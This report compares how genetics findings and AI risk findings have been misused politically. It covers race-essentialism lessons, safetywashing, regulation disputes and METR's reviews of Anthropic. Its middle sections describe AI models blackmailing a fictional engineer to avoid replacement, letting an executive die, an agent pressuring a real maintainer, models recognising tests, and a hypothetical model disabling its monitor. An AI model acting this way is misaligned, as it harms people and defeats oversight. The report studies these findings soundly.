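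2. Complex traits, such as success at school, have many causes, including many genes, the environment and the interaction of the two.
3. People inherit their surroundings along with their genes, and nobody has a convincing and ethical way to separate the two when comparing races. Lewontin's argument about the two plots of maize therefore applies to racial differences.

The figures on variation correct a common and very large overestimate. In an earlier study, American adults and high-school pupils guessed that 37 per cent of human genetic variation lies between races, more than the share between dog breeds (27 to 33 per cent).

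*Humane Genetics*, the 2026 teachers' edition by Donovan, Semmens and colleagues, shows how this works in class. Pupils begin with the fact that Black Americans are overrepresented in professional football and underrepresented in science and engineering. Two fictional characters, Robin and Taylor, disagree about why. Pupils draw each racial group as a circle, with larger circles for groups whose members vary more and more overlap between groups that are more alike. They then study the data and correct their drawings, ending with large circles that overlap almost completely.

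The edition also teaches pupils to check arguments for three errors: misreading evidence, leaving out inconvenient evidence, and claiming more than the evidence supports. A pupil who had learned to look for missing evidence could see that the 4chan table of education variants listed only those that fitted its claim.

But one of the lessons teaches that the environment has a large effect on the variation in human traits and genes have a small one. That is wrong as a general rule, because genes account for most of the variation in height in rich countries. A hereditarian could easily use this example to cast doubt on the rest of the course.

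### How much beliefs changed, and for how long

For the 2024 trial, the team recruited 15 teachers and 1,063 pupils in six states. Each teacher received 40 hours of training. The researchers randomly divided each teacher's classes into two sets. One set had three weeks of humane genomics followed by three weeks of standard genetics, and the other had the two in reverse order. Because the same teachers taught both sets, a difference between them can't simply be due to some pupils having better teachers. The standard lessons covered Mendel's laws, DNA and how genes produce proteins. In these lessons, teachers left race out of their examples of disease, so that the lessons would not increase essentialism and make humane genomics look better than it was.

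After three weeks, classes that had taken humane genomics scored 0.24 points lower on the essentialism questionnaire than the other classes (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.31). They also knew more genomics and saw races as less sharply separate. When the two groups swapped courses, the classes now taking humane genomics changed in the same direction.

The type of lesson explained 84 per cent of the variation between classes in how much influence pupils attributed to the environment, but only about 12 per cent of the variation in essentialist belief about race. Pupils evidently accepted the facts about the environment more readily than they gave up the belief those facts were meant to undermine.

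Donovan and colleagues also estimated that a teacher must teach 14 pupils for one of them to change their belief as a result, which is about two pupils in a class of 30. The confidence interval runs from 8 to 131, so the true figure could be as high as nearly four pupils per class or as low as one pupil in every four classes. This is a worthwhile gain from lessons that schools have to give anyway, but it hardly justifies the claim on the *Humane Genetics Curriculum*'s public page that the materials are "clinically proven" to reduce essentialist beliefs "robustly and effectively".

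The researchers gave their last questionnaire at the end of the six weeks. Even the pupils who took humane genomics first had finished it only about three weeks earlier, so the trial can't show whether the change lasted until the next school year. Donovan and colleagues think lasting change would need several such courses spread over years.

A shorter version may work nearly as well. In a second trial, the team gave 1,001 undergraduates at the University of California one-hour online lessons on different combinations of the three ideas, and again found less essentialism. The lesson on variation within and between races appeared to have the largest effect. The reduction did not depend on cultural values that correlate closely with political ideology.

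That seems to contradict the backfiring among conservatives. The results may differ because the students spent an hour working through evidence, while the survey participants received only a brief conclusion. The samples also differed, since even conservative students at the University of California chose a public university with a liberal reputation. Testing the one-hour lesson on a national sample of adults would help decide between these explanations.

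The teachers' edition cites a 2025 paper by Robbee Wedow and colleagues as evidence that the course works across races, sexes and worldviews. Teaching the course widely will be harder. Shuda, Butler and colleagues report in *The challenge of teaching K-12 genetic principles* (2025) that about half the middle-school pupils in their long-running outreach programme struggle to master even basic genetics, and American curriculum standards still concentrate on single genes.

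### From questionnaires to conduct

All these experiments relied on questionnaires, and pupils may write what they think the teacher wants. Donovan's team checked for this with a list experiment, in which people in one group see several harmless statements and report only *how many* they agree with. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. Researchers can compare that share with the share who agree when asked directly.

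Before the lessons began, the team checked whether pupils were hiding essentialist beliefs and found no sign that they were. Three weeks of lessons against essentialism might then teach pupils which answer sounds acceptable, and the earlier check could not detect that.

Even sincere answers reveal little about behaviour. The experimenters did not check whether participants later shared a misleading chart or treated a classmate differently. The title of the *Science* paper refers to reducing racism, but the trial measured beliefs that often accompany racism.

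The participants were also unlike the people who have misused genetics most. A fifteen-year-old with a vague idea that races are like dog breeds can correct it after seeing the numbers. The white nationalists who explained away their own DNA results already knew some of the numbers and used them selectively. Nothing in these trials suggests that a lesson would change their minds, though it might make other people less likely to be persuaded by them.

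*The sociopolitical in human genetics education* (Duncan, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024), published in the same issue of *Science*, argued that education must do more than counter essentialist beliefs. The history of eugenics supports this argument, since even a critic as well informed as Jennings kept some eugenic beliefs.

### The measures in order of evidence

This ranking is a judgement based on the trials described above. It reflects how good the evidence for each measure is, not how large the benefit would be.

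| | Measure | Main evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several weeks of lessons on human variation and the causes of traits | 1,063 pupils, supported by smaller trials | Modest fall in essentialism |
| 2 | A one-hour online lesson on human variation | 1,001 undergraduates | Fall in essentialism |
| 3 | Keeping race out of lessons on single-gene diseases | Small trials, the first with 43 pupils | Avoids a rise in essentialism |
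| 4 | Rejecting genetic explanations of population differences in news reports | 965 adults | Smaller rise in belief that intelligence is genetic |
| 5 | A brief message that race is not genetic | One representative experiment and a survey | Fall among liberals, rise among conservatives |
| 6 | FAQ documents and redrawn figures | Indirect only | Unknown |

Research teams seldom control the best-supported measures, because schools decide what pupils learn. The measures that geneticists use most have some of the weakest support. This is no reason to stop writing FAQ documents, but a team shouldn't treat one as proof that it has dealt with the risk of misuse.

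Testing an FAQ would be fairly easy. Researchers could show one group a summary of a study, a second group the same summary with the study's FAQ, and a third the summary with an unrelated text of equal length. They could then show all participants a misleading chart based on the study, ask them what it proves and whether they would share it, and repeat the questions some months later. Morin-Chassé paid his participants about a dollar each, so a trial with 3,000 people would cost far less than a genetic study of a million.

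## Who uses the findings of AI risk research, 2023 to 2026

People who study AI risk have had only a few years to get used to political users of their work, compared with more than a century for geneticists. AI risk researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers and users did not want. AI companies, governments and charitable donors pay for most of this research. The largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

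Companies do much of the research on their own models. They publish results in system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) and sometimes in separate papers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also issues risk reports every three to six months. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives transparency as the company's reason for publishing so much.

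Outsiders lack the records to do most of this work, but a company can also miss things in its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff came across transcripts they had overlooked, which led them to a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself, but it might not have noticed the missing transcripts if METR had not been about to read them.

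### Companies that want to look responsible

Critics call one misuse of this research "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability, and found that scores often rose with ability. For example, a more capable model answers more factual questions correctly, so it will probably do better on a test of truthfulness. Its developer can then advertise the higher score as progress on safety, even though it came from making the model more powerful.

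The charge fits some tests better than others. Reporting that its model resorts to blackmail doesn't improve a company's image, and a company interested only in publicity could publish less. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *‘Maybe me too’* that Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. But a reputation for honesty is also worth money, so a company that publishes bad news may still be acting out of self-interest.

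American officials made a different accusation in 2025, that companies were using fear of AI to shape regulation in their favour. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments should question who would benefit when big established companies ask for safety rules. In October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

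Rules can favour large companies. Compliance that costs $2 million a year would take a fifth of the income of a company that earns $10 million, but 0.01 per cent of the income of one that earns $20 billion. The California law that Anthropic had supported that autumn avoided most of this problem, because its heaviest duties applied only to companies that developed the largest models and had revenue above $500 million. Sacks also objected to different states having different rules, which is a fair worry about cost but has little bearing on whether the risks are real.

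### A slowdown that became a lawsuit

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Later that week, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together so that they could improve safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

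Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argued that the leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control safety.

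Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to slow down, and public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of that. But the suit could make companies more cautious about sharing safety plans, even though nobody has accused the researchers of anything.

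The politicians were no more welcoming. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies' leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation a year earlier that a company was trying to write rules for its own benefit, since such a company would not choose rules that could destroy it.

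### Governments that want security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its tests as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety". The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre on using AI to defend computer networks.

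The institute's staff continued to study misaligned behaviour, and to criticise research on it, after the name changed. Lionel Penrose had changed the research at his London department before he changed its journal's title, whereas the British government changed the institute's name first and used the new name to announce which research it no longer considered a priority.

The American government went further in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI, and that autumn it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

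Using security research to improve security is not appropriation. But if the US government mainly tests a rival country's models, most of the faults it finds will be in those models, and voters may conclude that American models are safe. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing models from both countries in the same way and publishing the results together.

### Campaigners and their sources

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. It was the first large campaign to use this research, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on harms such as bias in the texts that language models learn from, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied within days that the letter distracted people from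 those harms with fears about imagined future minds.

This was a mild case of appropriation, since Bender and Gebru's group agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. Most campaigning for a pause is different, because many of the researchers want a pause too, and some of them campaign for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the letter was too weak. That month he argued in *Time* for an international ban on large training runs, and said governments should be ready to bomb a data centre to enforce it. He was writing about action by states, and he later rejected violence by individuals. Critics still asked what a reader might do if convinced that a few companies were about to kill everyone.

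On 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that police arrested a Texas man and found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that detectives were looking for a young woman who had telephoned the arrested man's hotel. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

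Nobody appears to have traced the manifesto to particular research, the way journalists traced the Buffalo gunman's document. People who threaten AI companies also have different motives. One man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees was angry about a supposed theft.

Some campaigners have acted against violence by their own members. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI expelled one of its founders, saying he had assaulted a member and renounced non-violence. It also warned the police that he might be dangerous to AI developers. Stop AI could go further than the geneticists did in their statements after the Buffalo shooting because it knew the man and could report him.

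Companies have responded by tightening security, and Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products. In September 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. Protecting staff is reasonable, but such a system could also flag peaceful critics as threats, including people who only repeat Anthropic's own warnings.

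### The blackmail tests

The fourth group of users think the field is alarmist, and their favourite example is a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the first test that May, from the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model access to emails at a fictional company, which showed that another AI system would replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

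In June a team from Anthropic and three academic and research organisations published a larger study, with similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
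| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The American models did no better than the Chinese one, so anyone who cites these tests as a reason to avoid Chinese AI in particular is misusing them.

The researchers acknowledged that the tests were artificial. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real situations usually offer other options. In one version, which they called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did so. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, the researchers gave companies the modest advice to be careful about giving models sensitive information with little supervision.

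The 96 per cent figure measures how often a model chose blackmail in situations that the researchers had designed, and it is easy to misread as the rate in ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often a model meets such situations, which nobody knew. If one working session in 10 million resembled the test, a model that blackmailed 96 per cent of the time in the test would do so about once in 10 million sessions.

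### How the finding changed as it spread

The early news reports were fairly accurate. Nolan's headline gave the highest figure, but she quoted the caveats at length. Later accounts were less accurate. Rogelberg wrote in May 2026 that "across 16 models, Claude" had threatened blackmail in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, as if several companies' models were all Claude. Space Daily's headline, *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), gave the target as the people running the experiment, when it was a fictional engineer.

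The researchers were partly responsible for what the headlines emphasised. They included caveats, but they also wrote that the models had "calculated" blackmail as the best course and that the results pointed to a fundamental risk. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). Like Bruce Lahn, who linked variants of brain-size genes to the rise of civilisation, the researchers had encouraged the interpretation that attracted attention. But they had measured the behaviour they described, whereas Lahn had no evidence that the variants affected the brain.

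In April 2026 two guests discussed the study on Fox Business. The network's *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, as saying that every model "went outside of their credentials and permissions" and got into systems it had no right to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, the testers had given the model access to the emails.

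Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the scenario. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since the study.

Sacks was right that the scenario pushed the models hard, but they could have accepted being replaced instead of blackmailing anyone, and DeepSeek-R1 refrained from blackmail in about a fifth of its runs. A scenario revised 200 times can still show that models are capable of blackmail, though not how often they would do it in ordinary use. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly defends such tests as a way to map which situations lead to which actions.

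His last point has weakened since. Scientific American reported that later in 2026, during tests by the British institute, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Although this was not blackmail and began in a test, the maintainer was a real person.

### A better critique

The most useful criticism came from researchers who take the risks seriously. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (July 2025), all at the British institute, compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They described how the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the tapes that trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Earlier researchers had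 relied on impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research had similar weaknesses. Many studies lacked control conditions, a clear theory of what would count as scheming, or good reasons for describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. They noted that the work could affect policy and that the press often reported it in lurid terms, which made sound methods more important. They did not rule out scheming, and they wanted better experiments to test for it.

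David Heron, who attacked American eugenic fieldwork in 1913, also shared the general concern of the researchers he criticized. The fieldwork's funders took more than 20 years to act on the same criticisms. It is too early to accuse AI companies of being that slow, and Anthropic's next major study of blackmail used the kind of comparisons the critics wanted.

### What the finding was good for

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported experiments on why the models had behaved this way and how to stop it. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on extra material and measured how often each version misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

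| Extra training material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of dilemmas with explanations | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on nearly 30 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it improved the model's behaviour more on a broader assessment. Training on scenarios like the test can lower the score without making the model much safer elsewhere, and then the test no longer reveals the problem.

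Models' ability to recognise tests had already become a practical difficulty. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld its full blackmail results because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Haiku 4.5 was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test. A low blackmail rate for such a model could mean that it behaves well, or only that it recognises the test.

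People soon put the explanation for the blackmail to political use too. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered models acting through software tools. They thought that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Anthropic's summary on X mentioned "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too".

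The evidence does not establish that people who warn about AI are helping to cause what they fear. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, so training texts can affect a model's behaviour. But nobody tested whether removing the warnings from the training data would make blackmail rarer, and a company that knows about the effect can train against it.

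### The charge of eugenic ancestry

All these disputes concern what people do with the findings. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper published in April 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that something is wrong with the field itself. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

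Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The first eugenicists could work only over generations, by controlling who had children.
2. From the 1990s a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation, through genetic engineering and other technology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises this part of the argument.
3. Transhumanism connects the two. Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, promoted the idea in 1957, writing that humanity could "transcend itself", a passage that Globaia reproduces.
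4. People from these movements went on to found, fund or inspire organisations that try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most tasks.
5. The old prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, which harms marginalised people and concentrates power while talking about safety and benefits for humanity.

Some of the history is accurate. Huxley was a leading eugenicist, and later transhumanists adopted his term. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the study of existential risk, apologised in 2023 for a 1996 email in which he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has also written about selecting embryos for intelligence, which comes close to eugenics in the sense of controlling who is born. But the argument depends on a much broader definition of eugenics, one that includes building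 a computer program.

Critics object that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people who want opposite things. *Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary in the magazine Pirate Wires, criticizes Gebru for portraying men who spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes most AI regulation, once called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile (Torres 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*), yet he wants to speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky wants to ban. Gebru and Torres can reply that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about AGI and also set out to build it.

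Others accept part of the criticism. In a forum discussion of the essay *Conspiracy theories, left futurism, and the attack on TESCREAL*, one participant wrote that Gebru and Torres sometimes make false or misleading claims. But the participant also thought it was a real problem that theories giving great weight to future people can seem to justify atrocities in hypothetical cases, and that working on this problem would be more useful than complaining about unfair critics.

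A field's origins alone can't show that its results are wrong, since Penrose could use Ronald Fisher's method against the eugenics that Fisher supported. Capture is more damaging when researchers' beliefs also determine their answers, as Charles Davenport's did. But the blackmail results are easier to check than Davenport's pedigrees, because the researchers released code that other people can run.

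Capture is more plausible in the choice of research questions. Donors and companies that believe AGI is coming, and that it could be wonderful or catastrophic, pay for research on those possibilities. They have less reason to pay for research on whether anyone should build AGI, or on the discrimination that Gebru has studied. This could happen even if nobody involved were a eugenicist and every published result were correct.

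Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test a system with a defined job, such as reading X-rays, against a standard for that job, but nobody can specify every task and setting for a system that is supposed to do everything. Researchers can still test a particular model in particular situations, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Their results partly support the objection, because a model that passed tests resembling its training misbehaved in unfamiliar ones.

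## Which of these practices suit AI safety research

Several writers have compared genetics with AI, mostly to ask how governments should manage a new technology. In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson took the Human Genome Project's ethics programme as a model for governing algorithms. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review recommended the whole project as a "playbook". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified four precedents for AI: genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption.

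Others have written about the history the two fields share. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Gebru and Torres's argument that the AI safety movement has roots in eugenics. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) criticizes people who try to build intelligent systems for rarely examining the history of research on IQ and race.

Nobody seems to have asked whether the measures geneticists took against political misuse of their findings would work for AI risk research. The lessons below are therefore this report's inferences from the two fields' records, and they do not appear in the works cited for the facts.

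### How the two fields differ

People misuse genetics against groups whose members cannot leave them. The Buffalo gunman, for example, cited genetic studies to claim that races differ innately. A false claim about an AI model has no victims of that kind, and its harms are more scattered. It might lead legislators to pass a bad law, customers to trust an unsafe product, or somebody to threaten an executive. The rules that geneticists wrote to protect groups therefore have no close counterpart in AI. But some AI findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a method for making a model help with a cyberattack, which anyone who reads it can use.

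AI researchers also have an advantage over geneticists, who cannot run the experiment that would settle the dispute about test scores. A tester can run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions. Experiments could resolve many arguments about AI findings, provided people outside the company can run them.

In recent decades, most people who misused genetics were outsiders, such as the 4chan users who copied the education table. In AI, the most likely misuser may be the researcher's own employer or funder. A company can own the model, pay the testers, decide what they publish and then advertise the result. Genetics was last in a similar position before 1940, when eugenicists paid for some of its laboratories.

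Silence usually does more harm in AI safety research than in genetics. A geneticist who declines to compare the test scores of racial groups gives up little, because no available study could produce a valid answer, but a tester who keeps quiet about a model that can break into hospital computers leaves the hospitals undefended. Geneticists' silence has sometimes done harm too, as when the American Society of Human Genetics said nothing about badly drafted sickle-cell laws. Still, any measure that leads AI researchers to publish less needs a stronger justification than it would in genetics, especially since companies can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to withhold bad news.

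Finally, AI safety research has no society that represents the field and could put a resolution to a vote of its members, as the Genetics Society of America did. AI risk researchers work in companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and many scientists who attend the same conferences doubt that the risks are real.

### Saying what a test does not show

The evaluator METR has been unusually open about how it words its results. In a 2025 randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2025) expected some people to conclude that AI tools are useless. It considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising the programmers' mistaken belief, for which it had stronger evidence.

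METR decided against this because its own view of AI might be wrong. Many of its staff think AI is advancing fast and that society is unprepared, and hiding the slowdown would have removed evidence against that view. METR put the slowdown in the title of the main chart. It assumed that many people would see only the chart, so it added as much context as would fit in the title and subtitle, such as the programmers' experience and the size of the projects.

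Putting the caution on the chart itself improves on the geneticists' FAQ documents, because anyone who copies the chart also copies the caution. The education table, by contrast, circulated for years without its FAQ.

METR had learned from an earlier paper, whose well-known chart shows the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Many people thought the chart covered every kind of work, but METR meant it to cover only software tasks that a computer can mark. METR had discussed this limit at length in the paper but later wished it had been clearer in the blog post. In January 2026 one of its researchers listed more limits, including possible bias in the choice of tasks (METR, 2026). In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin still objects that people treat the chart as a bellwether of AI progress when its design cannot support that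 use.

Even careful wording can get lost in news coverage. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and stressed that the estimate was uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks and said Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

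The main objection to such cautions is that nobody has shown they have much effect. The cautious interview in Morin-Chassé's experiment had no clear benefit. A company could also use caveats to obscure an embarrassing result. A useful note therefore has to be short and correct both people who find the result reassuring and people who find it frightening.

### A sample note

Suppose that an outside team tests an imaginary model, Model A, in a simulated office. In 1,000 runs, the model can finish its task only by switching off a program that records its actions, and it does so 120 times. In another 1,000 runs it can finish the task with the program on, and it never switches the program off. The team could publish this note, with the first sentence printed inside the chart:

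> **Model A switched off its monitor in 12% of runs when the monitor blocked its task, and in none when it did not.** We designed this conflict and don't know how often real users create one like it, so 12% is not the rate in ordinary use. The model may also not be safe when there is no conflict, because with no cases in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. We did not test whether the model wants to escape or would resist being shut down. We tested only Model A, in the version released in March, so the result does not show whether other companies' models are better or worse. The developer gave us free access and could remove confidential details from our report. It removed one table, which lists the tools the model could use.

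The limit of 3 in 1,000 is the highest true rate at which finding no cases would not be surprising. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 runs is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A popular model might handle a million such sessions, and at that rate 3,000 of them would be cases.

A reporter who read the note would probably not write that the model disables its monitor 12 per cent of the time. A legislator could not honestly cite the note as proof that a rival's model is safer. The developer would also find it awkward to advertise that its model "never" disables monitoring in normal work, because a journalist could quote the sentence that contradicts the claim. Anyone who shared the chart would also share the comparison between the two conditions.

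The note would not stop someone from deliberately cropping the chart or shortening the sentence. It would not satisfy people who dismiss every artificial test, although the comparison gives them something specific to answer. In the genetics experiments, people who read about one trait changed their beliefs about others, so even sincere readers of this note might decide that AI systems in general are deceitful, whatever the team wrote about Model A. The note also could not prevent a developer from leaving the test out of its own safety report.

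### Controlled access to models and methods

OpenAI ran the best-known trial of restricted release in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in plausible prose. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones in stages, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version that OpenAI had released (parameters) |
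|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and roughly indicate its size.

OpenAI made some use of the delay by giving outside researchers early access. One team, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

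It seems more likely that the danger was small than that the caution worked, because no wave of misuse followed when two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. By 2024 a programmer could train a model of that size for about $700. Staged release delayed access to the full model by nine months at most, and meanwhile newspapers told the public that the model was "too dangerous to release". Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

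In 2020 OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. Many companies now offer their strongest models this way, while others publish models that anyone can download. When a model stays on the company's servers, the company can cut off customers who misuse it, and they have no copy to keep using. A company cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded, just as the NIH could not recall the data from Bryan Pesta's group.

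The main objection is that restricting access also suits the company commercially. It keeps rivals away from the model and lets the company refuse critics who want to test it. An independent panel could decide which outside researchers get access, so that the company doesn't choose its own examiners. But every extra person with access adds a security risk. METR's *Updates* record that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

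When a method is dangerous, researchers could publish the finding but withhold the working details. Suppose testers discover a phrase that makes a model give instructions for attacking a power station. They could tell the developer at once, and after 90 days report that the flaw exists and how often the phrase worked, without revealing the phrase. Computer security researchers already use similar deadlines. Without a deadline, a company could keep any embarrassing result secret by calling it hazardous.

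### Outside review, and what Anthropic removed

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the fullest trial so far of letting outsiders check a company's claims about risk. The reviews concerned how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on that question, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

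In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it admitted the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it gave readers less reason for concern than the private version did.

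Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

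Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before it was published. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts.

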